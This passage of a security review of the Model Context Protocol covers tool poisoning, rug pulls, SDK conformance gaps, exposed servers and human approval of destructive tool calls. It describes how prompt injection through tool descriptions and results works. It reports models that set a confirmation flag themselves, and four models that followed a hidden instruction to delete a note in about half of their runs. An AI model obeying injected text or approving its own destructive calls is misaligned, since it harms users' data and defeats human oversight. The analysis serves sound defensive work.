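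Finished applications can add protections that libraries lack. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven applications against four kinds of tool poisoning in November 2025. They rated 16 of the 28 combinations safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Four of the unsafe results came from Cursor, a code editor, and one from Cline, a coding assistant. Five of the seven applications didn't check tool definitions before using them, and the other two checked them only partially.

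Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't cleanly separate the two, because Cursor ran several models on its default setting while most other clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also attribute much of the protection they saw to models refusing, such as when three applications declined to read sensitive files. Shaikh and Montaruli's larger test suggests that a company can't count on a framework to make up for a susceptible model, but it doesn't show how much protection a well-designed application could add.

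### What can a host do?

Each measure below helps with some of these problems:

| Measure | Instructions in a definition | Change after approval | Interference with another server's tools | Instructions in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the full definition | If the reader spots them | If shown again | If the reader spots it | No |
| Store a hash and ask again on change | No, if already there at approval | Yes for text, no for code | Only if the text was added later | No |
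| Separate names by server | No | No | Prevents mix-ups, not steering | No |
| Scan definitions | Sometimes | Sometimes, if scanned again | Sometimes | No |
| Validate results | No | No | No | Where the format leaves little room for text |
| Never let text grant permission | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A host shows the full definition only if it displays everything the model will read, including parameter descriptions and any invisible characters. In one attack by Huang and colleagues, a tool for adding two numbers also asked for a piece of text. A careful reviewer might wonder why addition needs a text field. But review takes time and some knowledge of the subject, so it makes more sense for the company's administrator to review the tool once than for every staff member to do so before an address check. Some applications show descriptions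 on a settings page during setup, but the important details are harder to see when the model later calls the tool.

MCP's maintainers recommend that a client combining several servers distinguish their tools, for example by adding a prefix to each name, as in `company.search_records` and `addressfirm.search_records`. The host should choose these prefixes itself, because two servers can report the same name for themselves. Refusing duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI does, also prevents mix-ups, but the agent can't start work until somebody resolves the clash.

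A prefix lets the host send a call to the server the model chose. It doesn't ensure that the model chose the right one, especially if one server has copied another's description. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one genuine tool among up to eight impostors with the same description. Methods that chose by description did little better than picking at random. A prefix also can't stop the text of `check_address` from referring to `company.delete_record` by its full name.

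### What does a hash prove?

When the administrator approves `check_address`, the host can store a hash of its complete definition, which is a short value computed from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does. If a later definition has a different hash, the host can block the tool, show what changed and ask for approval again. This would catch the instruction added in June without anyone needing to recognise it as an attack.

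None of the 12 setups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested requested the tool list more than once per session, so the host has to keep its hashes of the tool definitions between sessions to have anything to compare. It should also hash each tool separately, because a server may offer a longer list to a user with wider permissions, and a single hash of the whole list would then change even if every definition stayed the same.

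Frequent harmless changes could wear the administrator out. The registry census *Same Name, Different Server* found that 36% of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description. The registry stores descriptions of whole servers but not tool definitions, so the rate for tools could be quite different. The census also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most were probably routine migrations, but a hash of the tool definitions wouldn't reveal such a move. The census therefore recommends that clients also store the server's host and a digest of any package they install, and alert the user if either changes.

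A matching hash shows only that the definition is the one the administrator approved. If `check_address` was already poisoned in March, its hash will still match every day after that, and the host will keep accepting the poisoned definition. A publisher's signature would add evidence of who wrote the text, but a dishonest publisher can also sign a deceptive description.

The hash also doesn't cover what the tool does. Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the server versions stayed the same. Three were weather tools with legitimate updates, and three others changed the form of their error messages after a reinstall brought in a different version of a supporting library. The seventh recommended documentation for Amazon's cloud services, and its answers gradually diverged from the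 originals. The researchers found no evidence of malice, but an attacker could change a tool's behaviour in the same way without changing its definition.

ProbeID, the researchers' own system, tries to detect this by recording a trusted tool's answers to test requests and later checking whether the tool still gives the same answers. They tried it on 16 agent tasks with some tools replaced by altered versions. The checks reduced the number of tasks in which wrong data reached the agent from 15 to nine. They missed the rest because the test requests never triggered the changes in two of the tools. The agent appeared to complete its tasks equally well in every case, so a user judging by the outcome would have missed the wrong data.

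This kind of checking would suit the company's `search_records` tool, ideally on dummy data. The company could test `delete_record` only on a copy of the database. The checks wouldn't detect a tool that returned the right answer while sending a copy of the customer's details elsewhere.

### Why can't a scanner settle the matter?

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags descriptions with instruction-like wording, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, all through the wording check, and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 ordinary descriptions. Some of the missed attacks used another language or were phrased as company policy, and others weren't in the description.

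Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for instance to recommend it for a different job. The advice to call `search_records` before `delete_record` could set off the same alarm, even though it makes the agent safer. An almost identical sentence from the address firm might be an attempt to gain access to customer records. The two sentences differ in who wrote them and why, which the scanner can't determine from the wording alone.

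A better scanner, perhaps one using a language model, could catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. But an attacker who can obtain the scanner can keep rewording a description until it passes. Even a perfect reading of the description wouldn't reveal what the code does. The detector for description-code mismatches needs the source code, which a client of a remote server usually doesn't have.

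False alarms also matter because poisoned definitions seem to be rare. The registry census used a pattern-based scanner on code from 14,353 servers and found no tool poisoning. That doesn't rule out disguised attacks, but even a scanner that missed more than half of them would have found some if they were common. An earlier study of 1,899 servers, cited by Huang and colleagues, found tool poisoning in 5.5%, and differences between the scanners may explain much of the gap. If the census is closer to the true rate, almost all alerts from a scanner with a 7% false-alarm rate will be false. Scanning still seems worthwhile as a low-effort way to choose which definitions a person should read first, as long as nobody treats a pass as approval.

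### Results and permissions

Under the MCP specification, clients SHOULD validate tool results before passing them to the model, but the specification doesn't define a valid result beyond matching the output schema, if there is one. This check helps more when the schema is narrow. A record number that must be a letter, a hyphen and four digits can't contain an instruction, but a free-text notes field can.

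The company can reduce the exposure by having `search_records` leave out the notes unless the task needs them. Finding duplicates might require only names, addresses and dates of birth. Customers can type into some of those fields too, but stricter limits on length and format would restrict what an attacker could write there. When a staff member asks for a summary of a customer's complaints, though, the model has to read what the customer wrote.

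For that reason, the host should never treat text as permission. If a customer writes in a note that a manager has approved the deletion of record C-2291, the model may act on the note and call `delete_record`. The host's code should still check whether the staff member has approved the deletion through the host's own interface, or whether company policy allows it without asking. It shouldn't accept the model's output as proof of approval, because the model may only be repeating the note. The host should also make its own check when a tool description includes a promise that the server will ask for confirmation, as the trading tool's did.

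This rule works whether or not anyone recognises the text as an attack, because the permission is stored where the text can't change it. But it protects only the actions that the host restricts, so it won't stop the assistant from following an injected note and leaking data through unrestricted searches and emails. To prevent that, the host would also need to control where data from a search can go.

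## Do developers implement what the specification requires?

A rule about token audiences protects the company's records only if the server's code checks the audience. Many developers rely on an SDK for this check, so if the SDK lacks it, the clients and servers built with that SDK probably do too.

In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) looked for such gaps in all ten official SDKs. They counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision of the specification. Of these, 59 are MUSTs that always apply, 78 are MUSTs that apply only under some condition, such as when a server uses HTTP, and 138 use SHOULD, MAY or a similar keyword.

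Checking ten SDKs against 275 clauses takes 2,750 judgments, so the researchers automated the work. They first converted each SDK's code into a common format that lists its functions, the calls to them and the conditions for each call. For each clause, a language model searched that list, read the matching source code and judged whether the SDK implemented the clause. If the model's confidence was low, it tried new search terms, and as a last resort it searched the whole codebase. The checks cost about $542 in total.

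| SDK | Unconditional MUSTs omitted (of 59) | Other clauses omitted (of 216) | All clauses omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 18 (31%) | 62 (29%) | 29% |
| TypeScript | 20 (34%) | 62 (29%) | 30% |
| Python | 17 (29%) | 76 (35%) | 34% |
| C# | 22 (37%) | 76 (35%) | 36% |
| Java | 24 (41%) | 82 (38%) | 39% |
| Rust | 26 (44%) | 90 (42%) | 42% |
| Kotlin | 36 (61%) | 111 (51%) | 53% |
| Ruby | 35 (59%) | 132 (61%) | 61% |
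| Swift | 35 (59%) | 135 (63%) | 62% |
| PHP | 42 (71%) | 169 (78%) | 77% |
| All ten | 275 (46.6%) | 995 (46.1%) | 46.2% |

The last row adds up the rows above it because the paper's printed totals don't match those sums. The paper's PHP figures also include nine clauses too many, but correcting them would change each overall rate by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

Some of these flagged omissions are false alarms. Human reviewers checked 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK. The SDKs had implemented 28 of the 200 flagged clauses (14%) and lacked 27 of the 200 unflagged ones (13.5%). If those rates hold across all the clauses, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the SDKs lacked about 47% of the clauses. The figures for a single SDK are less reliable; in Python's sample, seven of the 20 flagged omissions were false alarms.

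Some omissions may also be reasonable. The specification includes duties that an application has to carry out, such as showing a confirmation prompt, and SDK developers can fairly leave those to the application.

### Does optional wording explain the gaps?

Yang and colleagues blame SDK developers' omissions on how MCP's maintainers wrote the specification. It has to suit many kinds of agent, so most of its clauses are optional or conditional, and developers skip them. Their evidence is that the vast majority of the omissions involve such clauses.

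That share is about 78%, but these clauses also make up 79% of the specification, so the result would have been almost the same if developers had ignored the keywords. SDKs omitted 46.6% of the unconditional MUSTs and 46.1% of the other clauses, and six of the ten SDKs omitted the unconditional MUSTs at a higher rate.

The comparison is imperfect because the second group combines conditional MUSTs with SHOULDs and MAYs, which developers may treat differently. The reviewers also didn't report error rates by type of clause. But if optional wording were the main cause, we would expect developers to have implemented clearly more of the mandatory clauses.

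The choice of SDK made a much bigger difference, with omission rates from 29% to 77%. The four SDKs with the fewest omissions are also the four that had test versions ready a month before the July 2026 revision, according to Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026). A personal notes site, spinchange's *mcp sdks*, lists those four in the maintainers' top support tier, Java and Rust in the second, and the remaining four in the third, which matches the order in the table. A likely explanation is that the less mature SDKs had fewer people working on them and lacked features of every kind, mandatory or not.

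If so, the gaps should shrink as an SDK matures. The Ruby SDK was first released only a month before the June 2025 revision. It is in the third tier on that list, but MCP's maintainers have since announced on their blog that it reached the top tier. Its 61% omission rate is therefore probably a poor guide to the current version.

### Who would send the missing notification?

The study's main example is a clause under which a server that has declared support for tool-list notifications SHOULD notify the client when its list of tools changes. In the TypeScript SDK, updating a tool sends the notification automatically. The Python SDK has a function for sending it, but adding a tool doesn't call that function, so the server's developer has to.

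Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could use this gap to put instructions in a tool's description without alerting the client. MCP's security team acknowledged the report and agreed that servers should follow the clause as a "best practice".

Fixing the SDK wouldn't stop the attack, though, because the relevant code runs on the attacker's own server, and the attacker can remove the line that sends the notification. The notification also only tells the client that the list has changed. The client would normally respond by fetching the new list, so sending the notification might get the poisoned description to the model sooner.

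The client can protect itself by comparing each definition it receives with the stored hash, which works even if the server sends no notification. The clause still helps clients of honest servers notice new tools promptly.

### Is nearly every omission exploitable?

In the study's last step, a language model judged whether an attacker could exploit each omission. An omission counted as exploitable if, without the missing clause, an attacker could control what is sent or when. By this test, 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions were exploitable.

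Almost any rule in a messaging protocol limits the content or timing of messages, so the test excludes very little. The researchers report no error rate for the test, but their sample shows that the count is too high. The model marked all 93 of the Python SDK's flagged omissions as exploitable, including the seven in the sample that were not omissions.

The published examples vary widely in seriousness. The specification recommends that developers be able to configure how often their software sends pings, which are short messages that check whether the other side is still responding. The Python SDK had no such setting, and Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker could flood the other side with pings. But adding the setting wouldn't prevent this, because attackers would configure their own software to send pings as often as they wanted. The SDK's maintainers gave the issue their lowest priority.

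They gave their highest priority to a report about tokens. A client MUST NOT send a server any token that came from a different server's authorization server, but the Python client checked only that it had an unexpired token. The missing check belongs on the user's side, so adding it would protect the user even when the server is malicious.

Omitting a check could be serious if the intended victim would run it, but adding the check achieves little if the attacker would run it. The study doesn't divide its 1,265 cases by who would run the missing code, so the number of dangerous omissions is unknown.

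The maintainers' response doesn't settle this either. The researchers submitted 26 reports, 20 of them to the Python SDK. Its maintainers labelled 15 of those "ready for work" and marked the other five as duplicates of a proposal on conformance testing. The security team confirmed three more reports, and the Go and TypeScript maintainers confirmed one each. The researchers deliberately left the attacks out of their public reports to the SDK projects, so the labels mostly confirm that something was missing, not that anyone could exploit it. The maintainers also invited the researchers to contribute runnable tests, which could be more useful than hundreds of separate reports.

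### What do servers on the internet do?

A developer can leave a check switched off even if the SDK provides it, so running servers also need testing. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scans. In four rounds during July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers and tested 414 of them with Corvus, a purpose-built tool with 34 test modules. Padilla left out the denial-of-service tests to avoid disrupting service.

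Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. Some of the 380 required an API key or a fixed token instead, so fewer than 91.8% were open to everyone. In the one round where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) fit that description. Padilla also excluded servers that answered with an authentication error, which probably removed many of those that enforce OAuth properly. Some servers, such as a public weather service, may have no reason to require a login, and MCP makes authorization optional, so a server without it isn't breaking the authorization rules.

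More worryingly, the 640 servers offered 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no credentials. Padilla identified these tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas, and sent only harmless test commands. If such a tool works as described, anyone who finds the server can run commands on its machine. It's hard to see how this could satisfy the requirement for "proper access controls" unless the operator has isolated that machine for public use.

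Padilla manually verified 68 vulnerabilities and reported them to the developers. That is about one for every six servers tested, although one server can have several. The automated modules flagged more problems, including possible command injection on 38 servers, but Padilla hasn't yet measured how often the modules are wrong.

Two of the published cases show that an outsider can prove that a server broke a rule, even a vague one. The specification says that servers MUST "validate all tool inputs" but never defines this in detail. One server's search tool inserted the user's text directly into a database query. Another server's tool for fetching web pages would contact an internal address that cloud providers use to hand out credentials. Both servers broke the rule, and both have since been fixed.

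Corvus also tests for rug pulls by requesting the tool list twice and comparing the results, as a client could. According to Padilla's description, it compares each tool's name and input schema, so an instruction added only to the description would go undetected. Corvus also doesn't flag a change if the server sent a change notification. A malicious server could therefore pass the test by following the notification clause, which the Python SDK didn't implement automatically.

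Fixes are hard to confirm because servers appear and disappear quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. When a vulnerable server disappears, its developer may have fixed it or restarted it at another address with the same flaw.

### Do servers follow MUSTs more often than SHOULDs?

*Rules Are Not Suggestions* (Dreyer, 2026), an April conference talk, reports on a larger survey of 41,924 servers. Arcade, where Dreyer is an engineer, used one tool to scan source code and another to test running servers, and found that 94% of the servers failed at least one check. Arcade has a commercial interest in the result because it sells MCP hosting and server evaluation.

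That figure depends heavily on how many checks there are and how strict they are, so the rates for single rules are more informative:

| Rule | Keyword given in the talk | Servers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with status 401 when a request needs a token | MUST | 22% |
| Include the header that belongs with that answer | MUST | 24% |
| Publish the metadata document that names the authorization server | SHOULD | 67% |
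| Check the `Origin` header | MUST | Over 80% |

The `Origin` header identifies the website behind a browser request, so checking it lets a server refuse requests from a malicious page that the user has open. The highest and lowest failure rates in the table are both for MUST requirements, which again suggests that the keyword alone doesn't determine whether developers implement a requirement.

Whether anyone notices the violation probably matters more. If a server never answers with 401, a client may not start a login, and users will complain. A server that ignores `Origin` works normally until someone attacks it. The missing metadata documents fit this explanation less well, because clients need them to log in. But many of the servers without them may not use OAuth, and Dreyer doesn't specify which servers each rate covers.

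Dreyer also reports that 19% of 218,410 tools had an empty or incomplete input schema, but Afsar found no fatal schema errors in a random sample of local servers. The two results may be compatible, because an empty schema may be invalid without being fatal, and the schemas found by scanning source code may differ from those a running server sends. The 19% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of tools that don't work.

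Dreyer attributes the failures to the fact that "non-compliance has zero consequences". This explains the evidence better than optional wording does, although "zero" is an overstatement, because a server with a broken login loses users. Server age may also matter, since Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

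### What can a conformance test check?

MCP's maintainers released their conformance tests in January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. To test how a client logs in, the test program starts a mock MCP server and a mock authorization server, runs the client against them and examines the messages. *testclient* (2026), a small program written for these tests, acts as the client and goes through the whole OAuth login.

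The tester controls the other side of the exchange and can make it misbehave on purpose. For example, the tester could have the mock authorization server return the wrong `iss` value to check whether the client stops.

In April, Dreyer complained that few developers had heard of the suite and that it had no tests for the most common failures in Arcade's data, such as ignoring `Origin`. The maintainers have since adopted SEP-2484, a rule to keep the tests up to date with the specification. A proposal now can't become final until the suite has a test scenario for its requirements and the proposal's reference implementation passes it.

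The rule applies to proposals that change observable behaviour, which means behaviour that the other party could detect. This includes the content of messages, HTTP status codes and headers, OAuth redirects and, for local servers, the program's output and exit code. Each proposal needs a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD and gives either the check that covers it or the reason for leaving it out. If the existing rules had to go through this process, their entries might look like this:

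| Requirement | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Servers MUST reject a request whose header and body name different tools | Send a mismatch and expect HTTP 400 with error -32020. Otherwise, report a failure. |
| Clients must reject a login response with the wrong `iss` | Return another issuer's address. If the client redeems the code, report a failure. |
| Servers SHOULD return tools in a consistent order | Request the list twice. If the order changes, report a warning. |
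| Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Excluded, because it happens in the client's interface. |

The last entry wouldn't make anyone ask for confirmation, but it would record that no test covers the rule, which could keep people from overinterpreting a perfect score. In Model Context Protocol, a long list of exclusions is also a warning sign. If a proposal has ten MUSTs and excludes eight, either the requirements are hard to test or the author stopped too early.

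The rule isn't retroactive, so proposals that were already final don't need tests or a list of exclusions. The advice on confirmation prompts is older than the rule. Security advice about hardening an implementation is also exempt if it doesn't affect messages.

The tests may also make keywords such as MUST and SHOULD matter more than they did in the SDKs that Yang and colleagues examined. Violating a SHOULD produces only a warning, so an SDK can get a perfect score without following any recommendations. Developers who want a high score therefore have a reason to implement the MUSTs first.

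### What do the SDK tiers measure?

The test results feed into a public rating. Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed it because developers had no standard way to find out which features an SDK supported or how quickly its maintainers would fix a security bug. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* page gives the current requirements, including these:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
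|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the revision's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within seven days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required | Required | Not required |

The pass rate excludes tests for experimental features, tests that the maintainers have marked as pending or skipped, and disputed tests. An SDK can lose its Tier 1 status if its latest stable release fails any test continuously for four weeks.

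Tier 1 is reassuring about the behaviour the tests cover. Tier 2 is harder to interpret, because an SDK can fail up to a fifth of the tests and the rules don't limit those failures to minor features. An SDK that never checks `iss` could still qualify for Tier 2. A company that runs something as sensitive as the records server should check which tests its SDK failed, as well as its tier.

Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* page reports an official audit from 19 August 2026 that placed the PHP SDK in Tier 3. The SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and 38 of the 40 failures involved authorization. The SDK's developers had listed all the authorization failures in advance as known gaps. The SDK also had no stable release, which Tier 2 requires. Model Context Protocol's *mcp/sdk* page still describes it as experimental and reports that the project now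 measures its scores every week.

The client failures hardly matter to a company that only wants to build a server in PHP. They matter a great deal to somebody building a client, but the score doesn't separate missing features from missing protections. The known gaps include registering with an authorization server automatically and checking the issuer. A client that can't register automatically may be unable to log in, which is inconvenient but safe, while one that doesn't check the issuer may log in successfully and send its authorization code to an attacker.

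The perfect server score also contrasts with the clause study, which flagged more than 70% of all clauses as missing from the PHP SDK. The developers probably added features in the meantime, and the 67 tests probably cover only part of what the study examined.

### What does the SDK leave to the application?

The tests used for SDK ratings run against sample programs. Harper and Weinberger planned for each SDK's maintainers to write an example server with simple tools, such as one that returns a greeting. If the example passes, the SDK can produce conforming messages, but the tests don't check how other developers will configure it.

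Suppose the company builds its records server with the PHP SDK. Model Context Protocol explains in the SDK's documentation that the server can check a token's signature, issuer, audience and scopes, but the developer has to add the authorization component and supply the settings. The rules for scopes might look like this:

```php
new ScopePolicy(
    default: ['records:read'],
    tools: ['delete_record' => ['records:delete']],
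);
```

With these rules, a token needs the `records:delete` scope to call `delete_record`. If the developer forgets the second setting, any token that allows reading records also allows deleting them. If the developer supplies no scope policy, the SDK doesn't check scopes. A developer could also list the calendar server's address as an accepted audience, and the records server would then accept calendar tokens. None of these mistakes would change the SDK's score.

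Some of the SDK's other settings make mistakes easier to notice. Its protection against malicious web pages accepts only local addresses by default, so a public server that uses it refuses every request until the developer adds the server's real hostname. The developer will notice this on the first day, but the missing scope rule causes no errors, and the company may not learn of it until someone deletes a record.

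The company could also run the conformance tests against its own server, which Model Context Protocol allows for any implementation. The tests could reveal a missing header check or a wrong error code, but not the missing scope rule, because only the company knows that deleting a record should require a separate permission.

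## Does a person approve dangerous tool calls?

Even a correct scope rule can't stop the model from deleting the wrong record when the staff member's token permits deletions. MCP recommends keeping a human in the loop to catch such mistakes. The host can show that person a prompt before it sends the call, or the server can hold the call and send back a question for the host to relay, which MCP calls elicitation.

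Neither the host nor the server can detect whether the other asks the staff member for approval. The server receives only the call, and the tool definition has no structured field to indicate that the server will ask. The staff member may therefore have to approve the same call twice, or may never be asked because each program leaves it to the other.

### How does a server ask the user?

Before July, a server that needed an answer opened its own request to the client while it was still handling the call. Under revision 2026-07-28, the server answers the call with a question, and the client sends the call again with the user's reply. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients that can relay questions to declare this on every request. If the assistant's client does so, the records server might respond to the first `delete_record` call like this:

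```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently delete record C-2291?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
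            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-string"
  }
}
```

The host shows the question and must make clear which server sent it. The user can accept, decline or dismiss it. The client then repeats the call with a new `id`, the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`, a string where the server can store what it needs to continue.

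An "accept" in this form is weak evidence that a person approved the call, because the client fills it in. A badly written host could return "accept" without showing anybody the question. Elicitation's second mode avoids this by having the server send a link to a web page. The client MUST show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and the server MUST verify who opened the page. The company could put a confirmation page at `records.example.com`, where the staff member logs in and approves the deletion. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the link, and the server gets the decision from its own page. This is better evidence, but the staff member has to use a browser for every deletion.

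### What if the host can't relay the question?

The example call at the start of the report had an empty `clientCapabilities` object, which means the client hasn't offered to relay questions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server therefore MUST NOT send it any questions. Servers MUST also "handle" a client that fails to process a question, but the specification doesn't define whether that means going ahead or refusing, so the server's developer decides.

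A server that fails open deletes record C-2291 anyway. A server that fails closed returns an error and leaves the record alone. What the staff member experiences also depends on the host:

| | Host showed its own prompt, and the user approved | Host showed no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Server fails open | Deletion, approved once | Deletion, with nobody asked |
| Server fails closed | Refusal, although the user approved | Refusal |

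The top right cell is the dangerous one. The bottom left is annoying, and it gives developers a reason to fail open, since users will complain about a server that refuses calls they have just approved. *When Neither Side Confirms* describes a database server whose tool for dropping a whole database fails open in this way. It also describes a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", which only some clients do.

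Many servers that ask for confirmation use a third method. They refuse the first call and tell the model to repeat it with a flag such as `confirm=true`. This might catch a mistake, but it lets the model give a confirmation that should come from a person. In tests where the user had requested a deletion, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation.

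### How often does nobody ask?

*When Neither Side Confirms* measured both sides in November 2026. For the servers, it sampled the 200 most-starred of 17,554 eligible code repositories in the official registry, plus 800 chosen at random. A rule-based program extracted the tools and flagged the ones that looked destructive. Two language models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of these tools destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands.

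The rule-based program turned out to miss most destructive tools. In 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full, it had left 83% of them unflagged. The estimates below correct for that:

| What the server does by default | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Declares `destructiveHint: true` but doesn't ask | 20% |
| Accepts a flag or token that the model can supply | 8.9% |
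| Asks the user, but proceeds if it can't | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two rows together show that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%), which is the study's main figure for servers. The split between the two rows is much less certain, but it hardly matters here because both rows cover tools without server-side confirmation.

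So few servers use elicitation that the researchers read every sampled repository that mentioned it. They found 168 tools that ask the user by default before doing something destructive. When the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools fall back to a flag the model can set, 30 proceed anyway, and only 38 refuse.

An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP call through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 applications and 16 agent frameworks. By default, 32 hosts had no approval step (all 16 frameworks and 16 of the applications, including Cline, LibreChat and Open WebUI). Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, asked the user for approval. Whether Codex CLI asked depended on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code used a language model to classify the call.

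In the 39 hosts other than those last two, declaring `destructiveHint: true` changed nothing. Some prompted for approval with or without the hint, and the rest did not prompt even when it was set. A fifth of destructive tools declare the hint, but almost none of these hosts act on it.

Twelve of the 16 frameworks let developers add an approval step, but a developer building the company's assistant on one of them has to know the step is missing before they can add it.

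The researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application and worked out whether the call would run without anyone's approval by default. It would in 60.7% of the pairs, and in 74.9% when frameworks were included. Servers asked the user in only about 3% of the pairs with applications, so whether a person is asked to approve a call depends mostly on the host.

Live test results matched the source code. The researchers connected seven hosts to a small test server and asked each to delete a note. Five deleted it without asking for approval, while Crush and Codex CLI, run interactively, asked first. The researchers then ran five low-cost models through four frameworks that had no approval step. The list of notes contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. One model never deleted it, and the other four did in 479 of their 960 runs.

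### Which default would make the most difference?

If every application relayed elicitation questions, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 56.7%, because most destructive tools never send one. If every application instead prompted for each tool unless it was annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. This change wouldn't need a new protocol feature, because MCP's maintainers already say that a tool with missing hints should be assumed to be destructive and not read-only.

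Users would also see more prompts. The rule-based program flagged some tools as destructive that turned out not to be. Users would be asked about 82.6% of the pairs involving these tools, up from 32.5%. The study doesn't give a figure for plainly harmless tools such as `search_records`, but many of them also lack annotations, and the host would prompt for all of those.

The 5.4% figure also depends on the study's assumption that servers are honest. Most of the remaining pairs involve a destructive tool that its developer annotated as safe, presumably by mistake. A malicious developer would do this on purpose, so the figure doesn't measure how many deliberate attacks would get through. Even with honest servers, 5.4% is too low because it leaves out the destructive tools that the rule-based program missed. Including them raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

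Changing only the servers would work badly. If every destructive tool failed closed, no call would run without approval, but 71% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. In some of those cases, the tool would refuse a call the user had just approved in the host.

### How far can these figures be trusted?

The 60.7% figure depends on which hosts are included. The researchers also classified seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, using their documentation, and adding these lowered the share to 47.5%. The drop is about what you would expect if almost no destructive calls ran unchecked in any of the seven.

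The figures also cover only default settings. A company can switch approval on, and a user can switch it off by clicking "always allow". Each application counts equally, however many people use it, so 60.7% of pairs could correspond to a much larger or smaller share of real deletions.

Language models did most of the labelling. Two people independently labelled 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation in 58 cases. Whenever they disagreed about whether a tool was destructive, the models had labelled it destructive and the people had not. For example, the models counted renaming a project as destructive. Some of the unapproved calls would therefore do no lasting harm.

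A separate count gives a similar picture with a different method. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, searched GitHub for applications that connect to MCP servers and had a language model classify the code of 1,723 of them:

| Control found in the code | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logging of at least part of the MCP activity | 90.8% |
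| A list that enables or disables servers or tools | 77.2% |
| An approval step that blocks the call | 37.2% |
| Neither a list nor an approval step | 20.0% |

The 37.2% is close to the 32% (8 of 25 applications) that had a rule-based approval step by default in the November study, but the two numbers measure different things. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code they retrieved, while the November study followed the default path. This may explain why they describe the chat application 5ire differently. Majeed and colleagues describe it as asking before each tool call, with options to allow the tool once, always or never, while the November study lists it as having no approval step by default. Both could be right if the prompt is optional, or if the code changed between the two readings.

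Developer tools and software that manages MCP servers also make up nearly a third of the sample, and a program for testing a server may not need an approval prompt. The high figure for logging needs some care too, because an application qualified if it logged connections or errors, even if it didn't record which calls it made.

### Do people read what they approve?

A prompt protects record C-2291 only if the staff member notices that something is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic has since published the best available numbers on it.

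According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

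Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was replacing most prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so people might do better with their own files. But many people avoid prompts there too. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

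This makes the 5.4% look less attractive. A host that prompts for every unannotated tool would ask a person to review far more calls, but that person would be more tired by the time the deletion came up. If staff caught dangerous calls as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would still let about six in seven through.

People may do better when the prompt tells them more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to approve or deny. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four interfaces:

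| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
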